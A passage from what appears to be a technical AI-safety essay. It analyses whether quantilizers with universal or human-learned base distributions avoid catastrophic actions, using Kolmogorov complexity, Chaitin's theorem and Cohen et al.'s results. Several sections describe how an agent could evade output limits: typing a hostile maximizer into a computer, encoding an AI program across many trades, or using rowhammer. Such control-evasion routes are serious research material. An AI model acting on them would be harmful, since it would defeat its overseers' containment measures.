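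How many of these bits matter depends on how exactly the action has to fit the world. If one code in a million opened the vault, some working code would have a description of little more than 20 bits, by the result on simple members of ordinary sets. The objection is therefore strong when an action must match many exact and arbitrary facts about the world to cause the catastrophe, and weak when a wide range of actions would cause it.

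### Silence and repetition

Some actions are simple because their output is regular, and harmful because of the agent's situation. Suppose a controller sets a plant's cooling valve once a second for a day, with 1 for open and 0 for closed. Never opening the valve is a string of 86,400 zeros. If the base covers only strings of this length, a program doesn't have to specify the length, and an instruction to print only zeros, which contains no information about the plant, might take 10 bits. The action then has a weight on the order of one in a thousand, compared with $2^{-86{,}400}$ under a uniform base.

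Repetition can be profitable as well as harmful. Suppose a trading program crashes the market by sending the same 64-bit sell order 100,000 times. This action is 6.4 million bits long, but a program that outputs it needs only the order, a count of at most about 34 bits, and a loop, which total about 100 bits plus a constant.

Few actions are this simple, since fewer than $2^{20}$ strings (about a million) have programs shorter than 20 bits. A designer could therefore try to choose an encoding that makes the simplest ones harmless. Swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 doesn't help, because a string of ones is about as simple as a string of zeros. Requiring a special 64-bit code to close the valve adds only about 64 bits to the action's description, because a program can repeat the code as easily as a zero. As with a change of machine, a new encoding can lengthen descriptions by at most the length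 of a translation program, plus a constant.

### Actions that a search program finds

The action that a quantilizer is meant to avoid is the one with the highest utility. Let $U$ be a computable utility function over $n$-bit actions, and let $a^*$ be the best action, or the first of them if several tie. Then

$$K(a^*) \le K(U) + K(n) + c$$

To prove this, take a program that goes through all $2^n$ strings of length $n$, evaluates $U$ for each, remembers the best so far, and prints it at the end. The program has to contain $U$ and $n$, and the rest is a fixed piece of code of $c$ bits. It follows that

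$$m(a^*) \ge 2^{-(K(U)+K(n)+c)}$$

The action's weight can't fall below this minimum, even if the action is bizarre and no person has ever done anything like it. If $a^*$ is catastrophic, $m(C)$ can't fall below this minimum either.

The constant is small. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* uses a similar search in a theorem on near-optimal policies. The constant there covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements. The search takes a very long time to run, but this would matter only if the prior penalized running time.

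The bound requires a computable $U$, which is a mild condition because a quantilizer has to rank actions by $U$ anyway. If a program can only approximate expected utilities, it can estimate each one to within $\varepsilon/2$ and print the action with the highest estimate. That action is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and the program needs a few more bits to specify $\varepsilon$. Other highly ranked actions also get a guaranteed minimum weight. For example, the millionth best action needs at most about 40 more bits than the best, to specify its rank.

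A plan that is both very profitable and safe may be harder to describe than one that is only very profitable. Suppose the most profitable action is dangerous, and the designer would be happy with the most profitable action that meets a safety condition, which takes 50 bits to state. A search program for the safe action needs those 50 bits and a search program for the dangerous one does not, so the safe action's guaranteed weight is lower by a factor of about $10^{15}$. The guaranteed weights are only lower bounds, and some safe actions, such as buying an index fund, are simple for other reasons.

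### The bits of the world model

The function $U$ takes actions as input, but the designer cares about outcomes. $U$ therefore has two parts, a goal that scores outcomes and a model of the world that predicts an action's outcomes. The goal may be short, such as the amount of money in an account at the end of the year. The model has to cover the rules of the exchange, the other traders and much else, and all its bits count towards $K(U)$.

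If the goal takes 200 bits to describe and the model takes 10 million, the search bound guarantees the best action a weight of only about $2^{-10{,}000{,}000}$. The bound is useless for a 1,000-bit action, because a program that prints the action directly is much shorter than one that searches for it. For a billion-bit action, the bound shows that the best action is far simpler than a typical one, but the guaranteed weight is still far too small to worry about.

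The true weight may be much larger, because a program can use any function that has the same best action as $U$. If a crude 500-bit model of the market leads to the same plan, then 500 bits are enough. The crude model's best action may also be a different catastrophic action, in which case $C$ still contains a simple action.

Most of the model's bits also drop out if the base distribution depends on a context that already contains the model. The relevant quantity is the conditional complexity $K(x \mid y)$, the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when it has access to $y$. Shen illustrates the idea with someone who wants to send a string to a friend in as few bits as possible. If the friend already has a similar string, a shorter message will do. For a context $y$, the search bound becomes

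$$K(a^* \mid y) \le K(U \mid y) + K(n \mid y) + c$$

The table uses invented numbers to show the effect for an action a billion bits long. The context is a trillion bits long, so 40 bits are enough to specify where the model or the goal begins in it.

| Part of the program | No context | Context contains the model | Context contains the model and the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 10,000,000 | 40 | 40 |
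| Goal | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Length of the action | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Search code | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total bits | 10,000,330 | 370 | 210 |

A context can also help if it contains only the data from which a learning algorithm could work out the model. The program then needs to include the learning algorithm but not the model, and the algorithm may be much shorter. Shen's formula for the complexity of pairs implies that, up to logarithmic terms, a context can shorten the description of an action by at most the context's own complexity. A context must therefore have a complexity of at least about 10 million bits to remove 10 million bits from the description.

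A weight of $2^{-210}$ is still negligible, but the description now consists entirely of overhead, which depends on the machine. On a universal machine with a 20-bit instruction for "the best action, given this model and this goal", the same action has a weight of about one in a million. A designer who builds the base distribution from a high-level language that makes useful behaviour easy to express may come close to such a machine without intending to.

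Leaving out the context would keep the dangerous action $a^*$ improbable, but it would also give little weight to useful actions that fit the agent's situation. The designer therefore has good reason to supply manuals, logs and observations, even though the information that makes a good trade easier to describe also makes $a^*$ easier to describe.

### Computation outside the agent

An action can also be short because it leaves the work to something else. Suppose the agent acts through a keyboard and types a program $p$ into a computer, which then runs for a year. The agent's action ends with the last keystroke, so

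$$K(a) \le K(p) + d$$

where $d$ is the number of bits needed to reach a point where the computer runs typed text as code, including any route to the keyboard that the context doesn't supply.

The program's later behavior can be long and intricate, and it can depend on facts that the action doesn't contain. If the vault code is stored where the program can read it, the action doesn't need to contain the 1,000 bits, only a program that searches for them. The description no longer includes the world model, which made the search bound so weak without a context, because the program gathers facts from the environment as it runs.

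One such program is a maximizer that takes over the agent's task. A universal base distribution assigns the action of starting it a weight of at least $2^{-(L+d)}$, where $L$ is the length of the maximizer's code in bits. This bound holds no matter how bizarre the action would be for a person.

The search through $2^n$ actions happens only in the definition of $m$, which puts no limit on computing time. A program that the agent starts has to run on a real computer, so it must be fast as well as short, and it can't try every plan. The seriousness of the danger therefore depends on the length of the shortest program that can learn about its surroundings and pursue a goal at a practical speed. Nobody knows that length. It could be short if a few general principles are enough, given sufficient data and computing time. If competence requires a great many special-purpose parts, the program is long,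 and only cruder kinds of harm have short programs, such as filling every reachable machine with copies of the program, which requires little intelligence.

A time limit on sampling gives no protection here, because it applies only to the program that prints the action. That program can print 1,000 bits of keystrokes quickly, whatever the typed text does later. The agent may also be unable to predict what the text will do, since no general method can predict how an arbitrary program will behave. Its estimate of the action's utility may then be badly wrong, but the action still belongs to $C$ and contributes to $\gamma(C)$.

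### Proving that an action is complex

A designer who wants to use a universal base might try to certify that no member of $C$ has a short description. Searching for short programs can't establish this, because a search gives only upper bounds on complexity, as *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) adds that for any search time and any margin, there are many strings whose estimated complexity is still too high by at least that margin.

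Finding a short program for a catastrophic action therefore shows that the base distribution is dangerous, but failing to find one is little evidence that it is safe. For example, compression software would barely shorten a plan built from the binary digits of $\pi$, even though a short program can print the whole plan.

The designer could look for a mathematical proof instead, but Gregory Chaitin showed that this also has a limit. Take a formal theory that proves only true statements, and suppose that a program of $L$ bits lists all its theorems. Now write a program that goes through the list until it finds a theorem of the form "$K(x) > N$", for a fixed $N$ and any string $x$, and then prints that $x$. This program has a length of about

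$$L + 2\log_2 N + c$$

If $N$ is larger than this, the program can never find such a theorem, because it would then print a string too complex for a program of its length. With $L = 5{,}000$ and $c = 100$, the theory can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above 5,200 bits. Shen relates the argument to the Berry paradox about "the smallest natural number which cannot be defined by twelve English words", a phrase that defines the number in twelve words.

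Estimates of the limit vary with the machine and the theory. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) suggests that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, might have a complexity of 5,000 bits. Nearly all 6,000-bit strings are more complex than that, but ZFC can't prove this for any of them. Chaitin's tutorial *The Limits of Mathematics* uses a version of the programming language Lisp and finds that a theory of complexity $N$ can't prove that any specific object has a complexity above $N + 4{,}696$. Shen roughly estimates that the limit is at most 100,000 bits for most natural choices. By that estimate, a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity above the limit, but ordinary mathematics can't prove it.

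*On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) adds that an algorithm can calculate such a limit from the theory, but no single algorithm can produce, for every such theory, a specific string whose complexity is above the limit. Coin tosses will almost always produce one.

Chaitin's theorem is only a limited obstacle to a safety argument, because the argument needs a lower bound of far fewer than 5,000 bits. Suppose the designer uses $q = 0.01$ and will accept one catastrophe in a billion choices. Then $\gamma(C)$ must be at most $10^{-11}$, so no catastrophic action can have a description shorter than 37 bits. If the designer allows 10 more bits for the gap between the weight of a set and that of its simplest member, the bound to prove is 47 bits. The theorem doesn't rule out proving this, though it does rule out proving that any particular action has a weight below $2^{-5200}$, or about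 $10^{-1565}$, which is a much stronger guarantee than the designer needs.

To prove that no catastrophic action has a description of 46 bits or fewer, the designer has to check up to $2^{46}$ prefix-free programs, or about 70 trillion. The designer must show that each program either prints a harmless action or never prints any action. No general method exists for proving that a program runs forever, so a proof can require a new mathematical argument. The designer also needs a reliable test for whether an action is catastrophic. The statement to be proved may also be false, because the string of zeros that keeps the cooling valve closed has a description much shorter than 47 bits once the length is given.

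Choosing a different machine doesn't solve the problem. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports an objection by the philosopher Panu Raatikainen that the constant in Chaitin's theorem depends strongly on the choice of machine. A designer could exploit this by choosing a machine that accepts only programs preceded by 100 zeros and a one. On this machine, every action provably has a complexity above 100 bits. But the weights of harmless and harmful actions all fall by the same factor, so rescaling them to add up to 1 restores the original distribution. Without rescaling, the agent almost never does anything. A lower bound on $K$ is useful only if the machine also gives a reasonable share of its weight to some harmless action.

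If harm has no upper limit, even a proof that every catastrophic action takes at least 47 bits to describe is not enough to bound the expected harm. The designer would also have to show that worse catastrophes have descriptions long enough for their lower weights to offset their greater harm. This requires a computable lower bound on complexity that increases without limit, and Shen proves that none exists.

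### What counting can establish

These limits apply to proofs about particular strings, but counting the short programs still proves that nearly all long strings are complex. This would help a safety argument if being catastrophic had nothing to do with being simple. If $C$ were chosen at random, with each string having a one-in-a-billion chance of being included, the expected value of $\gamma(C)$ would be one in a billion under any base distribution over those strings, including a universal one. But the catastrophic actions discussed above are not a random selection. Repeating one order, choosing the best action under a utility function and starting a short program are all simple, and all are more likely to have drastic effects than a random string of commands, which will usually achieve nothing.

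The designer can remove the connection between harm and simplicity by scrambling the encoding at random. The designer tosses a coin once for each bit of the action, records the results, and flips each bit of the agent's output whose toss came up heads. Any fixed catastrophic action then corresponds to a random string, which is almost certainly complex, and the expected weight of $C$ equals its share of all strings of that length. The record has to stay out of the context, because a program with access to it could undo the scrambling.

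Scrambling makes it highly probable that any particular catastrophic action has no short description, which Chaitin's theorem prevents the designer from proving. But useful actions also lose the extra weight they had for being simple, so the base is no better at finding them than a uniform one. The quantilizer then needs a much smaller $q$ to achieve anything, which weakens its guarantee. Scrambling also does nothing about short programs typed into a computer that ignores the rest of its input, because even a uniform base gives these far more weight than it gives any single string.

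## What the quantile cut-off does to the weight

The inequality $Q(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$ holds for every base distribution, including a universal one, because its proof uses only the ranking and the position of the cut. But the inequality is reassuring only if $\gamma(C)$ is negligible, and a universal base removes that premise. Carey makes a similar assumption about the people who demonstrate the task. They may leave part of what they want out of the utility function, but their behaviour must respect the omitted part, so that the expected loss of the demonstrations stays below some fixed amount. When the base is $m$ there are no demonstrators, and the expected loss depends only on the lengths of programs.

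The remaining risk depends on $q$, $\gamma(C)$ and where the catastrophic actions rank. To make $q$ and $\gamma(C)$ easy to compare, let $q = 2^{-n}$ and $\gamma(C) = 2^{-k}$. Halving $q$ adds 1 to $n$.

### The risk at a given cut-off

If every catastrophic action ranks below the cut, the quantilizer never chooses one. If the catastrophic actions rank above everything else, it keeps as many of them as fit into the top fraction $q$, and

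$$Q(C) = \min(1,\; 2^{\,n-k})$$

The table gives the result for $k = 100$.

| $n$ | $q$ | Probability of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about $10^{-3}$ | $2^{-90}$, about $10^{-27}$ |
| 60 | about $10^{-18}$ | $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion |
| 90 | about $10^{-27}$ | $2^{-10}$, about one in a thousand |
| 100 | about $10^{-30}$ | 1 |

Each extra bit doubles the risk that a single action is catastrophic, until a catastrophe is certain. At $n = 90$, an agent that makes 710 independent choices has an even chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

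Harmless actions may also rank above the catastrophic ones. Let $t$ be their total weight, and suppose that the catastrophic actions come next in the ranking, with no harmless ones among them. As the designer lowers $q$, the risk at first grows in proportion to $1/q$. It peaks at $2^{-k}/(t + 2^{-k})$, when the cut is just below the last catastrophic action, and then falls to zero at $q = t$. With $k = 100$ and $t = 2^{-99}$, the peak is one in three. So a smaller $q$ is sometimes safer, but a designer can rely on this only if they know that the agent's highest-ranked actions are harmless, and in that case a maximizer would be safe too.

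Very small values of $q$ are also hard to reach. The simplest way to build a quantilizer is to draw samples from the base, estimate the utility of each and pick among the best. Finding one action in the top $2^{-n}$ this way takes about $2^n$ samples. An agent that evaluates a billion samples a second for a year gets to about $n = 55$. With $k = 100$, its risk is then at most about one in 35 trillion. An agent that searches more cleverly can reach a much smaller $q$, but its designer then needs another way to ensure that it picks among the good actions in proportion to $\gamma$.

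### How small $q$ has to be

If $q = 1/1000$ were small enough to get useful work done, a catastrophic set with $k = 100$ would be no threat. Carey's experiments used larger values of $q$, from 0.5 down to 0.01, which correspond to between 1 and 7 bits. In a task with a simulated hopping robot, the agent's explicit reward was its forward lean, while its true score depended on how far it travelled and how long it stayed up. Only the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation on the true score. In the car task and in video pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

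All these agents learned from human play, and people mostly play sensibly. A base distribution that contains no information about the task puts most of its weight on useless actions. Almost all random motor commands would leave a humanoid robot twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer with a uniform base over motor commands needs an astronomically small $q$ to make coffee.

Suppose that the good solutions to a task have a total weight of $2^{-s}$, that the catastrophic actions rank above them, and that everything else ranks below. To exclude everything worse than a good solution, the designer sets $q = 2^{-s} + 2^{-k}$. The probability of a catastrophe is then the catastrophic share of this weight:

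$$Q(C) = \frac{2^{-k}}{2^{-s} + 2^{-k}} = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{\,k-s}}$$

With $s = 80$ and $k = 100$, the probability of the catastrophe is a little under one in a million. With $s = 100$ and $k = 80$, the catastrophe is almost certain, and the agent finds a good solution only about once in a million choices. With $s = k$, the two outcomes are equally likely.

The table shows what happens to both examples at other values of $q$.

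| $q$ | Good solution ($s = 80$, $k = 100$) | Catastrophe ($s = 80$, $k = 100$) | Good solution ($s = 100$, $k = 80$) | Catastrophe ($s = 100$, $k = 80$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{-70}$ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| $2^{-80} + 2^{-100}$ | nearly 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | nearly 1 |
| $2^{-90}$ | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| $2^{-100}$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

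When the solution is simpler, a designer who makes $q$ too small may not notice. From the second row to the third, the success rate hardly changes, but the risk rises by a factor of about a thousand. A few dozen trial runs would probably show no failures at either setting.

When the catastrophe is simpler than a good solution, no choice of $q$ helps, because the catastrophe remains $2^{s-k}$ times as likely as a good solution as long as the cut-off leaves all the good solutions in. In the example that factor is about a million, so a designer who keeps the risk at 1% has to accept a success rate of about one in 100 million.

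The same ratio decides whether the agent is worth running at all. Say that a good solution is worth 1, a catastrophe costs $L$ and all other actions are worth nothing. For any $q$ that keeps all the good solutions, the expected value of a choice is

$$\frac{2^{-s} - L\,2^{-k}}{q}$$

The expected value is positive only if $L$ is below $2^{k-s}$. With $s = 80$ and $k = 100$, that limit is about a million, so the agent is worth running if a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as a good solution is good, but not if it is a billion times as bad.

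### Capping the utility and discarding the top

The calculation assumes that catastrophic actions outrank good solutions. A designer may be able to prevent this by capping the utility function, for example by giving full marks for one paperclip and nothing extra for a second. The catastrophic actions and the good solutions then tie for first place, and the risk depends on how the agent handles ties. Taylor's definition divides the probability among tied actions in proportion to $\gamma$, so the risk stays at $1/(1 + 2^{k-s})$ even if $q$ is far too small. With $s = 80$, $k = 100$ and $q = 2^{-100}$, the cap reduces the risk from certain catastrophe to about one in a million. Carey's definition lets tied actions come in any order, so catastrophe is still certain for this $q$ if the catastrophic actions happen to come first. With $s = 100$ and $k = 80$, the cap makes almost no difference under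 either definition, because the catastrophic actions have nearly all the weight of the tied group.

Another idea is to discard the very best actions as well as the mediocre ones. *Quantilization*, an index page on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists a 2023 question by the user Alex_Altair about why quantilizers don't do this. Discarding the top actions works well when the solution is simpler than the catastrophe. With $s = 80$ and $k = 100$, the agent can discard the top $2^{-90}$ of the weight, which removes every catastrophic action and only about one in a thousand of the good ones. The designer needs only a rough idea of $k$, because discarding anything between $2^{-100}$ and $2^{-81}$ leaves at least about half of the good solutions.

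With $s = 100$ and $k = 80$, the good solutions rank just below a block of catastrophic actions that has a million times their weight. To discard the block and keep the good solutions, the designer would have to know $\gamma(C)$ to within about one part in a million, and nobody can compute $m$ that precisely. Discarding the top-ranked actions also fails if some catastrophic actions rank among the good solutions.

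### Whether the solution or the catastrophe is simpler

The risk formula contains only the difference $k - s$, so any overhead that lengthens all descriptions equally cancels. Changing the machine can still shift this difference by up to twice the machine constant, because it can lengthen every solution's description by up to the constant and shorten every catastrophe's description by the same amount.

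The numbers $s$ and $k$ measure the weights of whole sets, while arguments about simplicity usually concern one solution and one catastrophe. *On the Conditional Complexity of Sets of Strings* (2019) writes out the logarithmic terms in the bound that connects a set's weight to its simplest member. If a finite set $D$ has weight $m(D)$, and $j$ is $-\log_2 m(D)$ rounded up, then

$$\min_{x \in D} K(x) \le j + 2K(j) + \Lambda(D) + c$$

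where $\Lambda(D)$ is small unless the set is exotic, in the sense of containing a lot of information about which programs halt. Say that describing $j$ takes 10 bits, and leave out $\Lambda(D)$ and the constants. A set whose simplest member takes 80 bits then has a weight between $2^{-80}$ and $2^{-60}$, and one whose simplest member takes 95 bits has a weight between $2^{-95}$ and $2^{-75}$. Even though the simplest solution is 15 bits shorter than the simplest catastrophe, the catastrophic set could be the heavier of the two. A comparison of single actions is convincing only if they differ by more than these terms.

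MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argues that the danger comes from the plans themselves and can be explained without murky ideas about agents or self-awareness. Its thought experiment is to draw a random plan from all those that could be written in a formal language, weighted by length, knowing only that the plan would achieve some superhuman feat. This is close to a quantilizer with a universal base, a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a $q$ equal to the total weight of the successful plans. Whether the drawn plan is likely to be lethal depends on whether lethal plans have most of that weight.

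One might argue that lethal plans get more weight because they are more robust. A plan that removes everyone who could interfere still works if many of its details change, so more versions of it succeed. One could object that nothing guarantees this in advance, and that many versions may not add much weight. Under $m$ we can calculate how much they add. If a general outline takes $b$ bits, a fixed number of further bits settles the details, and we ignore the overhead, then all the versions together have a weight of about $2^{-b}$, however many there are. If only a fraction $f$ of them succeed, those have a weight of about $f \times 2^{-b}$.

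So a plan's weight depends on the share of its versions that succeed, and halving that share lowers the weight as much as adding one bit to the outline. For example, a safe plan might have a 60-bit outline but work for only one in a billion settings of its details, because it has to leave everything else in the world undisturbed. Its successful versions would have a combined weight of about $2^{-90}$. If a lethal plan has an 80-bit outline and works for half the settings, its successful versions have a combined weight of about $2^{-81}$. The lethal plan is about 500 times as likely, although its outline is 20 bits longer. With other numbers the safe plan could be more likely, and nobody has measured the numbers for a real task.

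The risk also rises with the difficulty of the task. When the designer asks for something harder, the catastrophic set doesn't change, so $k$ stays the same, but good solutions become rarer and $s$ rises. While $s$ is well below $k$, the risk is about $2^{s-k}$, so each additional bit of difficulty doubles it. A quantilizer with a universal base could therefore be quite safe when it makes coffee and almost certain to cause a catastrophe when it designs a new technology, assuming that some catastrophic actions score well on both tasks.

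### An optimizer with a short output

A quantilizer with a small $q$ may not differ much from a maximizer that can output only a few bits. *Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output*, a LessWrong post by itaibn0 (16 November 2021), argues that a $2^{-n}$-quantilizer performs as well as a perfect optimizer that has to specify its action in about $n$ bits, and vice versa, up to a constant number of bits. The argument requires a rich encoding, in which the agent can specify an action by giving a program that outputs it. If the encoding doesn't allow this, the environment may, for example if the agent can type a program into a computer.

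To show that the quantilizer does at least as well, itaibn0 starts with a uniform base distribution over strings of at most $n$ bits. There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ such strings, so the best one has more than $2^{-(n+1)}$ of the weight. A $2^{-(n+1)}$-quantilizer must therefore choose it or an equally good one. If longer strings are also possible but the short ones keep a fixed share of the weight, a slightly smaller $q$ has the same effect.

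Let $a^*$ be the best action that has a prefix-free program of at most $n$ bits. Its weight under the universal base distribution $m$ is at least $2^{-n}$, so $a^*$ and any better actions together fill the top fraction $q = 2^{-n}$. The quantilizer therefore chooses only actions at least as good as $a^*$.

This also means that the optimizer satisfies the quantilizer's inequality, because it picks $a^*$ with probability 1 and $m(a^*)/q$ is at least 1. All the bounds on catastrophe and expected cost that follow from the inequality therefore apply to an optimizer with an $n$-bit output. With a universal base, these bounds give no protection beyond what a short output would provide.

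For the other direction, itaibn0 uses a pseudo-random number generator, a short program whose output looks like coin tosses, to produce a long list of actions that behave like fair samples from the base. About one in $2^n$ of them belongs to the top $2^{-n}$, so the chance that none of the first $8 \times 2^n$ does is about $e^{-8}$, or one in 3,000. The optimizer can specify the first such action with the generator, an instruction to carry out a numbered entry, and the entry's number, which takes about $n + 3$ bits. It can therefore choose an action from the quantilizer's top fraction, and it may find a better one.

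This step can fail if the utility function gives its highest scores only to actions that the generator doesn't list early. The list then contains no early hit, however random it looks. Epstein and Levin's theorem provides a firmer basis when the base distribution is universal, because under it any non-exotic set of weight $2^{-n}$ has a member with a description of about $n$ bits. By the bound in *On the Conditional Complexity of Sets of Strings*, an optimizer needs at most about $n + 2K(n)$ bits, plus a constant, to reach the top $2^{-n}$ if that set is not exotic.

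The post mentions that a careful proof has to deal with prefix-free codes, then glosses over the logarithmic terms. This is reasonable for most questions about performance, but the terms can matter for catastrophic risk. For $n = 100$, marking the end of a number takes at most about 14 bits, which corresponds to a factor of about 16,000 in $q$. If $k = 100$ and the catastrophic actions rank highest, increasing $n$ from 80 to 94 raises the risk from about one in a million to one in 64.

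### Equal performance and unequal risk

The equivalence also depends on how performance is measured, because the optimizer can match the quantilizer's typical choice but not always its expected utility. Suppose one action in a million within the top fraction has a utility of a billion and the rest have a utility of 1. The quantilizer's expected utility is about 1,000. With only 3 bits to spare, the optimizer will probably find nothing better than 1, and it needs about 20 more bits to specify the rare action. Because the rare action could be even rarer and worth more, no constant number of extra bits is enough for every utility function.

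An $n$-bit optimizer and a $2^{-n}$-quantilizer that perform equally well can still choose differently. The optimizer always picks the same action, while the quantilizer spreads its choices over the whole top fraction. Suppose the simplest catastrophic action has an 80-bit description and a weight of $2^{-80}$, and ranks first. The optimizer cannot specify this action when $n$ is below 80, but the quantilizer picks it about once in a million choices at $n = 60$ and half the time at $n = 79$. From $n = 80$ on, both always pick it. If the designer knows that every catastrophe takes at least 80 bits to describe, a 79-bit optimizer is much safer than a $2^{-79}$-quantilizer.

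The choice between a 60-bit optimizer and a $2^{-60}$-quantilizer makes almost no difference to a designer who doesn't know $k$. Suppose every whole number from 1 to 1,000 is an equally likely value of $k$, and the catastrophic actions always rank first. The optimizer causes a catastrophe if $k$ is 60 or less, which has a probability of 6%. For the quantilizer the probability is 6.1%, because it also has a 1/2 chance of causing a catastrophe if $k = 61$, a 1/4 chance if $k = 62$, and so on. These extra chances sum to about 1, so the quantilizer's randomness adds about as much risk as one more bit of output would.

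A limit on each choice puts no useful limit on what a long series of choices can do, because the bits from separate choices add up. Taylor describes a trading agent that buys or sells one share every minute, with a base that gives each option a probability of one half. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million entries it runs the record as a program. If the record is the source code of a hostile AI, the computer will run it. No single trade is more than twice as likely as it would be under the base, but a million trades amount to a million bits of output. Taylor doesn't expect an agent that quantilizes each trade independently to produce such a program.

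### What the bits measure

People at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output, and itaibn0 writes that they were generally dissatisfied with that approach. The post therefore concludes that quantilizers are a failure. This conclusion depends on the base distribution, which the post leaves out when it defines a quantilizer as an agent that picks from the top fraction of all strategies. LessWrong's definition has the agent select from "a distribution of human-like actions", and MIRI also suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them.

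One commenter replies with the example of people who steer a robot by joystick and succeed in making coffee about half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer trained on their attempts succeeds every time, because the top quarter contains only successes. The commenter describes this as equivalent to a human imitator plus a superintelligence that can output only 2 bits, which serve as the random seed for the imitated person. However capable the superintelligence is, it can only choose among things a person might have done. With 2 bits it can choose the best of four attempts, at least one of which succeeds 94% of the time. With a third bit it can choose from eight, and the figure rises to 99.6%.

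The $n$ bits therefore measure a distance from the base. According to *renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, an agent becomes a quantilizer when it trades its score against the largest log ratio between its probabilities and those of the base. A $2^{-n}$-quantilizer keeps this log ratio to at most $n$ bits. To choose a particular 1,000-bit action with certainty, an agent needs 1,000 bits if the base is uniform over such strings, and about $K(x)$ bits if the base is universal. If the base is modelled on people, the agent needs one bit for each time a person's probability of that action must be doubled to reach 1. Under a human base, a catastrophic action with a 50-bit program might require 200 bits, and a harmless habit with a long description might require only 2.

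The same commenter notes that two agents with equivalent outputs may work differently inside, and one may be more likely to use rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly reads the same memory cells until neighbouring cells change their contents. A limit on output bits assumes that the agent can affect the world only through its output, but an agent that searches hard for ways to raise its utility may find another route.

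Another commenter asks whether the argument assumes a uniform base. itaibn0 answers that the argument only requires about one in $2^n$ random strategies to carry out any given strategy that takes $n$ bits to specify. This could happen without a universal prior. Random motions might mostly cancel out, leaving a few directed ones that add up to the strategy. Or the agent might type the strategy into another computer and then shut itself off, so the rest of its random string has no effect.

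Whether a real environment is rich enough depends on how many bits the agent needs before its output begins to work like a program. If a robot with a uniform base needs 1,000 motor commands to reach a keyboard, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being right, reaching it takes about 3,300 bits. The equivalence still holds up to a constant, but the constant is too large for the equivalence to imply anything about a quantilizer with $n = 100$. An agent that already acts through a command line might need only a few dozen bits.

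## When the base distribution is learned from human behaviour

A designer who distrusts the universal distribution could have the agent watch people act and update the universal prior on what they do, so that actions no person would take get less weight. A quantilizer could then use the updated prior as its base. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell find this insufficient in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025). They study agents that may depart from a learned base by only a limited amount, which is close to what a quantilizer does. They prove that such a limit allows almost optimal behaviour as soon as something new and easy to describe happens, however safely the people in the data acted.

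### The Bayesian imitator

In this setting the agent acts in one long sequence of steps and observes the result of each action. A trusted policy, such as a group of people, chooses the actions for the first $k$ steps, and then the machine takes over. The designer assumes only that these people would never cause the particular catastrophe the designer wants to avoid.

A hypothesis $\nu$ about these people is a program that reads the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next step. Its prior weight is $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. After every step, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The Bayesian imitator $\xi$ predicts the next action $a$ after a history $h$ with the weighted average of all the hypotheses:

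$$\xi(a \mid h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(a \mid h)$$

To measure how far one policy departs from another, Cohen and his co-authors use the KL divergence, which is the expected log ratio of their probabilities, taken under the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. It is zero if the policies are identical, and infinite if $\pi$ ever does something to which $\beta$ gives probability zero. Swapping $\pi$ and $\beta$ can change the value greatly.

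By this measure $\xi$ imitates the trusted policy $\tau$ very well. If a program of $L$ bits describes $\tau$, then $\xi$ gives every sequence of actions at least $2^{-L}$ times its probability under $\tau$, so the total divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\xi)$ is at most $L$ bits over any number of steps. If describing the people takes a billion bits, the divergence over a trillion steps averages at most a thousandth of a bit per step.

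### Closeness to the imitator and closeness to the person

Training makes $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\xi)$ small, so the imitator $\xi$ gives a reasonable probability to whatever the person $\tau$ does. Safety depends on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$, where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, because the agent must not do what the person would never do. Proposition 1 of *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* uses a two-way choice to show that an agent can be close to the imitator without being at all close to the person.

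Suppose a person never pulls a certain lever, and an imitator pulls it with probability 0.5%. The divergence of the person from the imitator is $-\log_2 0.995$, or about 0.007 bits. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the person, because the agent sometimes pulls the lever and the person never does. With a smaller positive probability in place of 0.5%, the person's divergence from the imitator can be made arbitrarily close to zero, while the agent's divergence from the person remains infinite.

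If pulling the lever has the highest expected utility, a 0.005-quantilizer with the imitator as its base always pulls it. A quantilizer with the person's true distribution as its base never pulls it, whatever the value of $q$. More observation narrows the gap between the two distributions only slowly, because a limited record contains little information about very rare choices.

Even with a very accurate imitator, a quantilizer can end up choosing only from actions the person rarely or never takes. Suppose the imitator gives a careful person's usual action a probability of 99.9%, and the utility function ranks that action below the alternatives. A quantilizer with $q = 0.0001$ then selects entirely from the remaining 0.1%. That remainder includes actions the person occasionally takes and actions the person never takes but to which the imitator still assigns some probability. The quantilizer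 ranks them all by utility, so it does not favour the ones the person really takes.

### What happens when something is new

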